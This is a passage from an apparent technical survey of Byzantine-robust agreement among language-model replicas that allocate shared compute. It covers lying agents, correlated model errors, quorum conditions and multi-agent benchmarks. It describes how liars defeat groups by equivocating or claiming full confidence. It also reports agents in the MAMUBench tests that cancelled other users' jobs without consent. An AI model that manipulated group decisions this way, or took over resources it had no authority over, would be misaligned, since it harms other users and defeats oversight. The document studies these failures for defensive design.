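An operator therefore needs to know only an upper limit on how many replicas are lying. The first row also shows that part of the benefit doesn't depend on liars being present. With 15 honest replicas and f = 6, the filter leaves each model only about three numbers from the middle of the list, which makes it much easier to settle on one.

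The filter helped less in a network where some replicas had no direct link to each other. The unfiltered models already agreed in most runs there, as long as the number of liars stayed within that network's limit.

### Liars who stay within the honest range

On the fully connected network, the filter kept working even with more than seven liars. The theorem allows this because it implies only that some liars could defeat the group. These liars proposed extreme numbers, which the filter removes, and nobody had told them about the filter. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer liar could evade it by proposing numbers within the honest range.

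In the idle-GPU example, two liars who both report 24 do little damage if everyone receives the same reports. They can do more damage by equivocating. Suppose they report 20 to R1 and 24 to R2, and each honest replica averages the numbers that remain. R1 gets 21 and R2 gets 23. The honest replicas' values were up to 4 apart and are now at most 2 apart, so repeating the procedure brings them closer.

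It may never bring them to the same whole number, though. Suppose two honest replicas have reached 21 and the other three have reached 22. The liars now report 21 to the first two and 22 to the other three:

| Replicas at | Numbers received | After filtering | Average, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 21, 21, 21, 21, 22, 22, 22 | 21, 21, 22 | 21 |
| 22 | 21, 21, 22, 22, 22, 22, 22 | 22, 22, 22 | 22 |

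Nothing changes, and the liars can continue this indefinitely. The experiment couldn't reveal the problem because each liar sent everyone the same number.

A difference of one GPU is harmless in an estimate of next week's demand, but it matters for grants because replicas that divide 21 GPUs and replicas that divide 22 may assign the same GPU to different agents. So although the filter can improve the models' estimates, the replicas still need an exact agreement protocol before they issue grants.

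### Votes weighted by confidence

When a group of models answers questions instead of choosing an arbitrary number, it can give more weight to the models more likely to be right. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), each model gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. A model first adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and counts supporters only to break a tie.

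They tested groups of seven in which six models were "malicious", far above the one-third limit. On a fully connected network, with ten questions per task, the majority was right this often:

| Source of the confidence figure | School mathematics | Judging whether requests are safe |
|---|---|---|
| The model states it | 90% | 30% |
| A classifier reads it from the model's internal activity | 100% | 100% |

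The "malicious" models were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside an honest GPT-4o-mini, and they answered as well as they could rather than deliberately lying. Zheng and colleagues picked questions that the stronger model would usually get right and the weaker ones would often get wrong. The experiment therefore shows that a group can sometimes identify its most competent member when the others report their confidence sincerely.

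A liar can claim to be certain. Suppose six honest replicas answer "2 GPUs" with a confidence of 0.9, and one liar answers "4 GPUs" with a confidence of 1.0. Every honest replica that hears the liar adopts its answer. Even if they all kept their own answers, "4 GPUs" would win because its average confidence is 1.0, against 0.9 for "2 GPUs". One liar therefore beats any number of honest replicas that report a confidence below 1.0. Reading confidence from internal activity doesn't solve this if the liar's owner runs the classifier, because the owner can report any figure.

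### Scores that the receiver computes

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, remove the sender's confidence from the procedure. Each model judges the answers it receives:

1. It answers the question and sends the answer to its neighbours.
2. It works through the problem again and gives its own answer and each neighbour's answer a score between 0 and 1.
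3. Among the neighbours' answers that score lower than its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It reconsiders its own answer in the light of the rest.

The models repeat the exchange for six rounds. F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours that any reliable replica may have, including honest ones that make mistakes.

Discarding messages could split the replicas into disconnected groups, so Lee and colleagues require enough links to make the network (F + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of replicas, at least one group has a member with r or more links to replicas outside that group. In an (F + 1)-robust network, at least one replica can still pass information to all the others after every replica has ignored F neighbours. Seven fully connected replicas form a 4-robust network, which is enough for F = 3.

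Lee and colleagues compared their method with confidence-weighted votes in groups of seven. The liars always claimed a confidence of 1.0 and sent answers that a weak model had given to unrelated questions. The last two columns show how often most of the honest models reached the right answer on a fully connected network.

| Questions | Honest models | Liars | Confidence-weighted votes | Receiver's scores |
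|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 4 GPT-4o-mini, 2 GPT-3.5-turbo | 1 | 49% | 78% |
| Common sense | 4 GPT-5, 2 GPT-4o | 1 | 17% | 83% |
| Harder mathematics (AIME 2025) | 4 Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 2 Qwen3-4B | 1 | 0% | 77% |
| Harder mathematics (HMMT 2025) | 4 GPT-5.6-sol | 3 | 10% | 93% |

Confidence-weighted votes still did badly with better models. Before they heard from the others, all four copies of GPT-5.6-sol answered every HMMT question correctly. They then gave up nine out of ten correct answers because the rule gave more weight to agents that claimed to be certain.

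Receiver-side scoring limited the damage, but discussion still lowered accuracy in this experiment. Four of the seven models were right every time at the start, so a plain majority vote on the first answers would have scored 100 percent. After discussion, the score was 93 percent. Discussion helps weaker models more, because they can learn from better ones. In one test on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, the weaker honest models improved from 43 to 60 percent.

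The method also depends on the receiver's judgement. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident model may give correct answers low scores, discard them and stay wrong. The liars in their experiments sent answers to other questions, which a capable model can easily recognise, so a carefully argued wrong answer would be a harder test.

The larger difficulty for a coordinator is that the method requires questions whose answers a replica can check, and a replica can't check how much compute A needs. It can check whether a proposed division follows from the recorded requests, but an ordinary program does that more reliably than a language model. Each replica also produces its own answer, and nothing forces these answers to be identical.

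### Choosing an answer without a leader

DecentLLMs, a design from *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025), produces a single answer by dividing the models into workers and evaluators. Every worker answers the user's question. Every evaluator then gives each answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria, such as logical consistency and agreement with known facts. The evaluators exchange their scores, combine them with a fixed formula and choose the highest-scoring answer.

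The evaluators have no leader who proposes an answer for the others to accept or reject, so a bad leader can't delay the decision. In the tests, they took about 221 seconds to reach a decision regardless of how many liars there were. In simulations of two designs with leaders, each consecutive bad leader added to the delay.

DecentLLMs chose the right answer to 71 of 100 difficult exam questions. Jo compares this with 64 for a rule that accepts a leader's answer if it gets two thirds of the votes, and 50 for a rule that requires a simple majority. Both figures assume the leader always proposes a mediocre answer, ranked about a third of the way down the list for the first rule and halfway down for the second. Real leaders would sometimes propose the best answer, so the true advantage is probably smaller.

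The design keeps more of the classical techniques than the other two. Participants sign their messages, the network is synchronous, and a broadcast protocol stops a worker from sending different answers to different evaluators. Language models write and judge the answers, and ordinary code handles everything else. The design also assumes that most workers and most evaluators are honest.

The formula is the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. Jo tested it with eight honest evaluators and a growing number of liars, who gave a bad answer full marks and every honest worker's answer zero. The group still chose a correct answer with up to six liars, but it chose the bad one with seven, even though honest evaluators were in the majority.

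This probably happened because the honest evaluators disagreed with one another. In a geometric median, every evaluator pulls the result towards its own scores with equal force. Seven liars with identical scores pull in the same direction, while the pulls of eight honest evaluators with different scores partly cancel out. Lee and colleagues similarly criticize the method as fragile when scores vary widely.

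In this example, the honest answer would have won under a simpler formula, in which the evaluators add up the five scores for each answer and take the ordinary median of the totals. With seven liars and eight honest evaluators, the median for an honest worker's answer is the lowest total that any honest evaluator gave it, which was 66 for the best answer. The median for the bad answer is the highest total that any honest evaluator gave it, which was 39.

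The bad answers in this test were easy to spot because they contained advertisements and altered numbers, but the evaluators still misjudged some honest work. With one liar among nine evaluators, one wrong answer got a combined score of 83 out of 100, and one correct answer got only 56.

### What larger models change

Experiments with small models can show that instructions are no substitute for a protocol, but not how often a stronger model would fail. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, had groups of 50 models choose between two arbitrary options, with no liars present. Groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never agreed in 20 attempts, while groups of GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus always did. The stronger models were more likely to adopt the majority's choice. In one run, 1,000 copies of GPT-4 Turbo agreed.

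An arbitrary choice is also the easiest to agree on, because nobody has to give anything up. Companies sharing a coordinator would each prefer a division of compute that favours their own agents. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) tests models with conflicting preferences. A group of 36 models must agree on red or blue. Each model is promised £0.20 if everyone chooses its preferred colour, £0.15 if everyone chooses the other, and nothing if they disagree. Each sees only its neighbours' choices.

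Under the six sets of conditions that all seven models faced, groups of GPT-5.6-sol agreed in 129 of 180 games. Groups of the other six models, which were older and open, agreed in 2 of 1,080 games in total. Most of GPT-5.6-sol's failures occurred in a network of nine tight clusters with few links between them. In that network, it agreed in 18 of 30 games when neighbours could exchange messages and in none of 30 when they couldn't. In the other networks, it agreed in 111 of 120. A coordinator can avoid such clusters by linking all its replicas directly.

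GPT-5.6-sol did well partly because it readily gave up its preferred colour when most of its neighbours had chosen the other. These games had no liars, but liars could exploit this readiness by posing as supporters of the colour they want.

Current models can also reach the right decision without agreeing. Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, gave models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families separate facts about a staffing problem and took the median of their final estimates as the decision. In the harder of two tasks, one fact was a duplicate and another cancelled a contract. When the models could explain their estimates to each other, the median was accurate in 164 of 240 runs, but in 72 of those their estimates still differed by more than one worker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 achieved both accuracy and agreement in all 40 of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 5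 of 40.

These figures probably understate what the models can do, because Gao asked them for little reasoning and never asked them to agree. They also suggest that a coordinator should have models discuss the facts, then use an agreement protocol and a fixed rule to turn their estimates into one decision.

### A liar in a game with something at stake

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) gave the agents preferences and included a liar. In each round, four models announce a word and then decide whether to cooperate. If all four cooperate, each earns 10 points. Otherwise, each model that cooperated earns nothing and each of the others earns 3. The liar always promises to cooperate and never does.

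In response, the honest models reduced their rate of cooperation from 98 percent in the first round to 43 percent in the second, though some kept cooperating and earning nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in the test, permanently stopped cooperating in all 17 four-player games it played as an honest participant. That protected its own score but couldn't restore cooperation, because the rules required all four players to take part. A coordinator that required a quorum of all four replicas would have the same weakness.

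As in the number game, the models' behavior depended on what they were told about their situation. El Mir and colleagues ran games without a liar in which each model saw messages from only two of the other three. When the instructions mentioned this limit, all four models cooperated in 5 percent of rounds. When the instructions omitted it, all four cooperated in every round. The second version also omitted the number of players, so both omissions may have contributed to the difference.

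The liars in all these tests followed simple instructions or fixed scripts. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained to mislead a group could still do so despite existing Byzantine defences, but that retraining the honest models largely removed its influence.

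## Theory and measurement: honest replicas that make the same mistake

A group of language models can also approve a bad decision when no member is trying to mislead the others. Suppose the coordinator lets urgent jobs bypass max-min fairness. A's job isn't urgent, but A asks for all 12 GPUs and explains persuasively why the job can't wait. Each replica passes the explanation to a language model, which judges whether the job is urgent. If all four replicas use the same model with the same prompt, A may well convince all of them.

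The replicas then sign one vote each, reach a quorum and issue the grant. The theorems don't rule this out, because they assume at most f replicas compute a wrong answer. Here f is 1 and four replicas are wrong. If the replicas share a model, a prompt or a data source, a single cause can push the number of failures above f. This requires no collusion, unlike the July 2026 incident in which agents acted together.

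*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses a simple model of shared failure. With probability ρ, all members of a group are right or wrong together, and otherwise each errs independently. The table gives the chance that a bad request reaches a quorum if each replica wrongly approves one bad request in ten.

| Replicas and quorum | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
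| 4 replicas, quorum of 3 | 0.37% | 5.2% | 10% |
| 10 replicas, quorum of 7 | 0.0009% | 5.0% | 10% |

With ρ = 0.5, six more replicas barely lower the risk, and no number of them can bring it below 5 percent. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit for another model of correlation, in which even the best rule for combining the answers leaves some error, however large the group.

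### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers met this problem earlier in ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and names cost as a major obstacle. The method looks very reliable if versions fail independently, because if each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

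*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a large test of this assumption. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

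Individually, the versions were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more versions failed together, and on two inputs eight did. If version i fails on a fraction pᵢ of inputs, independence predicts that two or more fail with probability

1 − P₀ − P₁,

where P₀ is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ), the chance that none fails, and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. For these versions, that comes to about 126 inputs in a million, a tenth of the actual number.

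Some of the shared mistakes were gaps in reasoning. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved versions from both universities, so separating the teams had not prevented them from making the same mistakes.

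Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one program, and noted that using more versions might still give a system the reliability it needs. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had made inaccurate statements about their work.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

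Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, but the benefit depended on which programs voted together. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 must therefore have averaged more than 400 failures each, slightly worse than the average single program.

### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

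Recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent judges,

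n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is now the average correlation. For these three, the result is 1.4. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a thousand judges would provide less evidence than two independent ones. The formula doesn't predict how often the majority is right.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that erred on a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

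A vote can beat its average member more easily than its best one. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) examined programs written by 12 models for 224 problems. Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 percent. This was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and that share fell below 30 percent when all the programs came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

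Different models help most when there are many ways to be wrong. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had one model produce 12 solutions to each of 30 competition mathematics problems. The model's own most common answer was right 36.7 percent of the time. Choosing the answer that a panel of four different models favoured raised this to 56.7 percent, the most that any choice among those solutions could achieve. Liu gives the chance that all M models agree on one wrong answer as

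s^M · E[(1 − p)^M].

Here p is the chance that a model solves a particular problem, E is the average over all problems, and s is the chance that a model picks the most tempting wrong answer when it fails. The panel agreed unanimously on a wrong answer for 14 percent of questions in a multiple-choice test, but never for the competition problems.

A replica that can only approve or reject a request has one way to be wrong, so s = 1. If s were 0.5, unanimous errors among four models would be 16 times rarer. The results from competition mathematics therefore probably overstate how much a mixed group would help a coordinator judge whether A's job is urgent. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) may be a closer comparison. In that study, three models decided the outcomes of prediction markets, and when the DeepSeek model was wrong, the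 Llama model was also wrong 77 percent of the time.

### Three conditions on the quorum

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) adds shared mistakes to the theory of Byzantine agreement. In its model, honest replicas follow the protocol and never sign two conflicting decisions, but they may misjudge a request. At most f of the N replicas are Byzantine, and at most e honest replicas approve the same invalid decision. At most u honest replicas fail to support a valid decision, because they reject it, abstain or answer too late.

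The quorum size q then has to meet three conditions:

- Invalid decisions must fail. Such a decision can collect f votes from Byzantine replicas and e from mistaken honest ones, so q > f + e.
- Conflicting decisions must not both pass. Any two quorums must again share an honest replica, so their smallest possible overlap, 2q − N, must be greater than f. Mistaken replicas don't affect this condition, because they still sign only one decision.
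- Valid decisions must be able to pass. The Byzantine replicas may withhold their votes, and u honest votes may be missing, so q ≤ N − f − u.

Take ten replicas with f = 2 and u = 1:

| Condition | e = 3 | e = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid decisions fail | q is at least 6 | q is at least 8 |
| Conflicting decisions don't both pass | q is at least 7 | q is at least 7 |
| Valid decisions can pass | q is at most 7 | q is at most 7 |
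| Possible quorum | 7 | none |

If five honest replicas make the same mistake (e = 5), they and two Byzantine replicas could approve an invalid decision under a quorum of 7. A quorum of 8 would prevent that, but two Byzantine replicas and one hesitant honest replica could then block every valid decision.

Together, the conditions on invalid and valid decisions require

N > 2f + e + u.

With e = 5, the group needs 11 replicas. An 11th replica solves the problem only if it doesn't share the mistake. If it runs the same model as the five mistaken ones, e rises to 6 and the group needs 12, and adding more copies of that model never provides enough replicas.

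For the coordinator with four replicas and a quorum of three, e can be at most 1. If R4 is Byzantine and R1 and R2 both believe A's explanation, the false claim gets three approvals. No honest replica can hesitate either, because u must be zero.

A designer could instead count every mistaken replica as Byzantine and use the ordinary 3f + 1 rule. With f = 2 and e = 3, that would take 3(2 + 3) + 1 = 16 replicas instead of 10. He and Yu need fewer because a mistaken replica doesn't equivocate.

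The guarantee from He and Yu is statistical, because e and u are limits that hold with a stated probability. If each limit fails at most 5 percent of the time, both hold at least 90 percent of the time. They haven't measured e or u in a real system, and they illustrate the method with invented figures for seven replicas and f = 1. Seven copies of one model have e = 5 and u = 2, so no quorum works. A mixed group has e = 2 and u = 1, so a quorum of five works.

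He and Yu prove that counting votes can't guarantee valid decisions unless designers assume something about the replicas' judgement or add an outside check. The signed votes could be the same whether every replica is right or every replica is wrong, so a rule based only on the votes must treat both cases alike.

### The case for redundancy

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, want critical AI systems to use 3f + 1 models that decide by Byzantine agreement. They argue that attackers can get around a model's safeguards, that formal proofs don't scale to large models, and that a model may behave deceptively. Designers should therefore expect any single model to fail. The Space Shuttle followed the same principle, with four computers that could outvote a faulty one.

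Those four computers ran the same software, so the Shuttle carried a fifth with an independently written program. deVadoss and Artzt likewise recommend models with different designs and training data. They acknowledge that the guarantee fails if one flaw affects more than f models, and that models with the same flawed objective could agree on a bad decision. They therefore accept the principle behind He and Yu's objection, but do not measure whether different designs would limit shared failures to at most f models.

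In an example from deVadoss and Artzt, five models in a self-driving car classify an object on the road. Four classify it as a plastic bag, one as a person, and the car drives on. deVadoss and Artzt present this as redundancy correcting a faulty model, but the votes would be the same if the object were a person and four models had made the same mistake. With five models, f = 1 and a quorum of four, He and Yu's conditions allow at most two honest models to share an error.

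The measurements support a modest case for redundancy. Voting cut the average number of failures by two thirds in the experiment by Ron and colleagues, and it protects against a single model taken over by an attacker. But the measurements don't justify relying on 3f + 1 models to withstand any f failures in judgement, because these failures tend to come in groups larger than chance would produce. He and Yu's warning is well founded, but how serious the problem is for a particular coordinator depends on a value of e that nobody has measured.

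*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) makes a formal case for redundancy. Its algorithm combines the output probabilities of several models and either returns an output or abstains. The algorithm's risk is comparable to that of the safest models in the group, even if nobody knows which those are. It needs some of the models to be safe and their likely outputs to overlap, and it can't help if every model has the same flaw. A coordinator that judges urgency loses little by abstaining, since it can fall back on the ordinary max-min division.

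### When a different model or a fixed check helps

A different model lowers e only if it rejects bad requests that the others approve. Using models from several companies doesn't ensure this. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, six leading models from four companies had an effective number of 1.9. Adding five smaller open models, which made different mistakes, doubled it to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on their own. Weaker models can also raise u by rejecting valid requests.

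Using different models helps little if they all read the same false information. If A's explanation refers to a deadline in a shared calendar that someone has altered, every model may accept the deadline. In that case, the replicas need separate sources of information.

A deterministic check, meaning a program that always gives the same answer to the same input, can replace the models' judgement on some points. It can confirm that a division uses no more than 12 GPUs, assigns none twice, and follows from the recorded requests. If every honest replica refuses to sign a decision that fails the check, the models' errors on those points no longer count towards e. No program can tell whether A's job is truly urgent, but the coordinator could give each agent a weekly allowance of urgent hours and have a program check whether A has any left.

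Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, tested two ways of detecting arguments that a liar had corrupted while leaving the verdict unchanged. A trained language encoder caught at most 8 percent of them, while a fixed comparison of wording caught 38 to 80 percent. Both wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest arguments. But their protocol did not protect the group against false evidence.

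A check can also make replicas fail together if its code is wrong. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were ordinary code too, and some of them failed on the same inputs. The check should therefore be small enough to test thoroughly, and different teams can write separate versions for different replicas.

An operator can estimate e by running the replicas on requests whose correct answers it knows, using the same models, prompts and data sources as in normal operation. For each bad request, it counts the honest replicas that approve. If it accepts a 5 percent risk, e is the smallest number that the count exceeds in at most 5 percent of cases, with a margin for sampling error. It estimates u in the same way from valid requests.

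Correlations between pairs of replicas can't replace this count. Three replicas that each err half the time can be uncorrelated in pairs, yet all err together in a quarter of cases or never. Comparing pairs is still useful for choosing models. If two replicas wrongly approve Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T bad requests and err independently, they should share about FᵢFⱼ/T of those errors, as Nogueira and colleagues calculate for programs. With 50 and 40 wrong approvals out of 500 requests, that is four. If they share 30, replacing one of the models may help. The operator can test this by running the same requests with a new model in that replica, changing nothing else, and checking whether e falls.

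Ruling out rare failures takes very many tests. If none of 500 bad requests is approved by more than three honest replicas, the operator can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.6 percent of similar requests would be. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million requests with the same result. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence between versions at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

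The word "similar" also matters, because agents write their own requests. A can keep rewriting its explanation until the replicas accept it, so an average over ordinary requests may be far too optimistic. He and Yu recommend including deliberate attacks in the tests, such as false documents that all replicas read and instructions hidden in the material. They would repeat the measurement whenever a model, prompt or data source changes, and typically every 30 days otherwise.

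## Experiments: agents drawing on one compute budget

Agents that request compute can also waste it even when no one lies. *Worse Together*, by Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, measures how much work agents complete when each serves a different user and no coordinator allocates the compute.

### Four users, 92 jobs and too few tokens

In one scenario, four users share a budget of 100 million tokens, but their jobs need 288 million. Tokens are the pieces of text that providers count to measure a language model's work.

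| User | Jobs | Tokens needed | What the user says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 | 72 million | They are the evidence for Monday's launch review |
| Viktor | 10 | 54 million | They are for a paper, and the later ones add less |
| Omar | 40 | 72 million | They are routine checks, and he can do without some |
| Rosa | 2 | 90 million | Friday would be fine |

All the jobs start automatically. At their planned speeds they use 320,000 tokens a minute, which exhausts the budget in a little over five hours, but most of them need 15 hours to finish. Almost none of them will finish unless someone intervenes. If the right jobs are canceled early, all 40 of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's can finish using 99 million tokens.

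An equal division would work badly here. Max-min fairness would give each user 25 million tokens, enough for 13 of Nadia's jobs, 13 of Omar's and four of Viktor's. Rosa would get less than a third of what her two jobs need, and might get no useful result from it.

The agents can message one another, see every job on a shared display, and change the number of workers on a job. They can also cancel any job, including other users' jobs. The system records who cancelled a job but doesn't check who owns it.

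Paliskara and colleagues gave each job a value that matches the priority implied by its user's message. The agents see the messages but not the values. A run's score is the total value of the completed jobs, as a percentage of the highest total possible within the limits. The 25 scenarios have 4, 8 or 16 users, and each is normally run 20 times. They are part of MAMUBench, a benchmark of 74 scenarios that also includes ones about a clinic's calendar and about group orders and bookings.

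### Separate agents against one agent for everyone

For comparison, a single agent received all the users' requests and managed all the jobs. The table shows average scores.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

With Opus 5, the single agent beat the team in all 22 scenarios that had usable data. With the other four models, it won in 18 to 22 of 25 scenarios. These counts hardly changed when Paliskara and colleagues replaced their values with random ones that kept the same order of priority, so the result doesn't depend on the exact values.

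In larger teams, most agents never acted. The share that acted at least once fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of 16 for Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6-sol. For Sonnet 5, even the number of active agents fell, from about 2.6 per team to about 1.6. Large teams could also stop early. In 96 percent of runs with 16 copies of GPT-5.6-terra, no agent tried to change anything in the last third of the night.

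Larger teams' lower scores were correlated with low participation, late starts and especially tokens spent on unfinished jobs. But teams of different sizes had different scenarios, so the correlation doesn't prove that inactivity caused the lower scores.

### Cancelling other people's jobs

GPT and Qwen agents cancelled other users' jobs, or cut them to zero workers, without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 never did. A language model judged consent, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't compare its verdicts with human ones. The model didn't count a cancellation if the owner had agreed beforehand or was told afterwards, so these figures leave out jobs that an agent cancelled without asking and then reported to the owner.

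Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. This isn't surprising, because in the example, jobs that need 188 million tokens have to stop before the rest can finish. If Viktor's agent cancels the other 82 jobs, his ten finish and the total is higher than if nobody had acted, although three of the four users get nothing.

By total value alone, the takeover is therefore an improvement. The single agent also cancels jobs, but the users asked it to manage all their jobs, and nobody gave Viktor's agent that authority. The total doesn't reflect this difference or who bears the loss.

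A separate measure of fairness catches part of it. If xᵢ is the share of user i's work that was completed, weighted by value, the Jain index for n users is

(x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n(x₁² + … + xₙ²)).

The index is 1 when all users do equally well, and 0.25 when only one of four gets anything, as in Viktor's takeover. The plan that completes Nadia's 40 jobs and five of Viktor's has an index of about 0.5, so a sensible plan can be quite uneven. Opus 5's teams spread their results more evenly than those of Sonnet 5 and the GPT models. The index doesn't measure consent either, so an operator would need to count cancellations separately.

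### Adding a lead

Paliskara and colleagues then gave each Claude team a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in the other the lead gave advice and the other agents kept their tools. Both versions beat the leaderless team at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points.

When the lead also had an explicit rule to rank jobs by value per unit of resource, the teams with 4 and 8 users did better than the single agent, but the teams with 16 did not. Adding rules about releasing unused reserves and deferring to the lead changed the average score by less than one point.

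The comparison with the single agent is somewhat biased in the lead's favour, because every lead was told to put the budget where it did the most good and not to aim for equal shares, whereas the single agent was only told to do its best for everyone. Provider errors removed many runs, including 227 of 500 for Sonnet 5 with the ranking rule and exclusive control.

Exclusive control also prevents agents without the tools from cancelling one another's jobs, an advantage the score doesn't measure. A weakness of the ranking rule is that the lead learns what a job is worth from the user who wants it done. The users in this study described their work honestly, but if Omar had called his routine checks essential to the launch, the lead would have had little basis for ranking them below Nadia's.

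### A lead without an order of priority

A lead doesn't always help. In a related test, four agents each had to repair a piece of software and merge it into a shared project before a deadline. They shared one or two test machines, and there wasn't time to test all four repairs. With Opus 5, teams achieved 81 percent of the best possible value, while a single agent achieved 92 percent. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 93 percent.

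In the hardest scenario, the repairs needed 130 minutes on one machine and the deadline was 105 minutes away:

| Hardest scenario | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 79% | 79% |
| Team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead that has no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team that knows the manager's order of priority | 97% | 67% |
| The same, and the last in the order must withdraw | 83% | 95% |
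| Team with a lead, the order, and a lead that drops the last repair at once | 95% | 96% |

The last three rows come from only four or five runs each, so small differences between them mean little. But an unguided lead clearly did worse than no lead, and Opus 5 teams needed only the order. The teams' main problem was deciding what to leave out. Without help, they merged the more valuable of two repairs first in 19 to 49 percent of cases, compared with at least 97 percent for the single agent.

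Agents can also act before they have read a relevant message. In the group orders and bookings, one user had a special request, and other agents nearly always sent it to the agent that placed the order. That agent had read the request before committing in only 47 to 67 percent of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The group honoured the request in 73 percent of the Opus 5 reruns with the check and 46 percent without it. A coordinator could similarly block an agent from changing a shared plan until it has read its messages about the plan.

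### Language models as dispatchers

A model put in charge of the others needs to assign work well. Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* by giving models a table of costs and asking them to match workers to tasks at the lowest total cost. Larger models found valid and optimal answers more often, but cost more to run. Some invalid answers gave one worker two tasks, which in a compute pool could mean promising the same GPU hours twice.

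The Hungarian algorithm solves this problem exactly, and its running time grows only with the cube of the number of tasks. A model is more useful for judgements needed before the calculation, such as how long a job will take.

Amayuelas and colleagues also tested models in a cooking game with up to six workers. In one design, a central model chose every action. In another, the model wrote a plan whenever orders changed, and the workers chose their own actions. The second design used the workers better and left them idle less often. Planners did better when they were told each worker's abilities, and struggled to infer them from the workers' performance. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The workers all shared one goal, so the tests don't cover users who compete.

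### Identical agents choose the same server

Without anyone to assign work, agents that run the same model tend to make the same choice. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had agents choose between two servers. In the last round, nine jobs remained. Server A could finish six and server B two, and all nine agents had just seen proof that A was working again after a failure. If m agents choose A and b choose B, they complete

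min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

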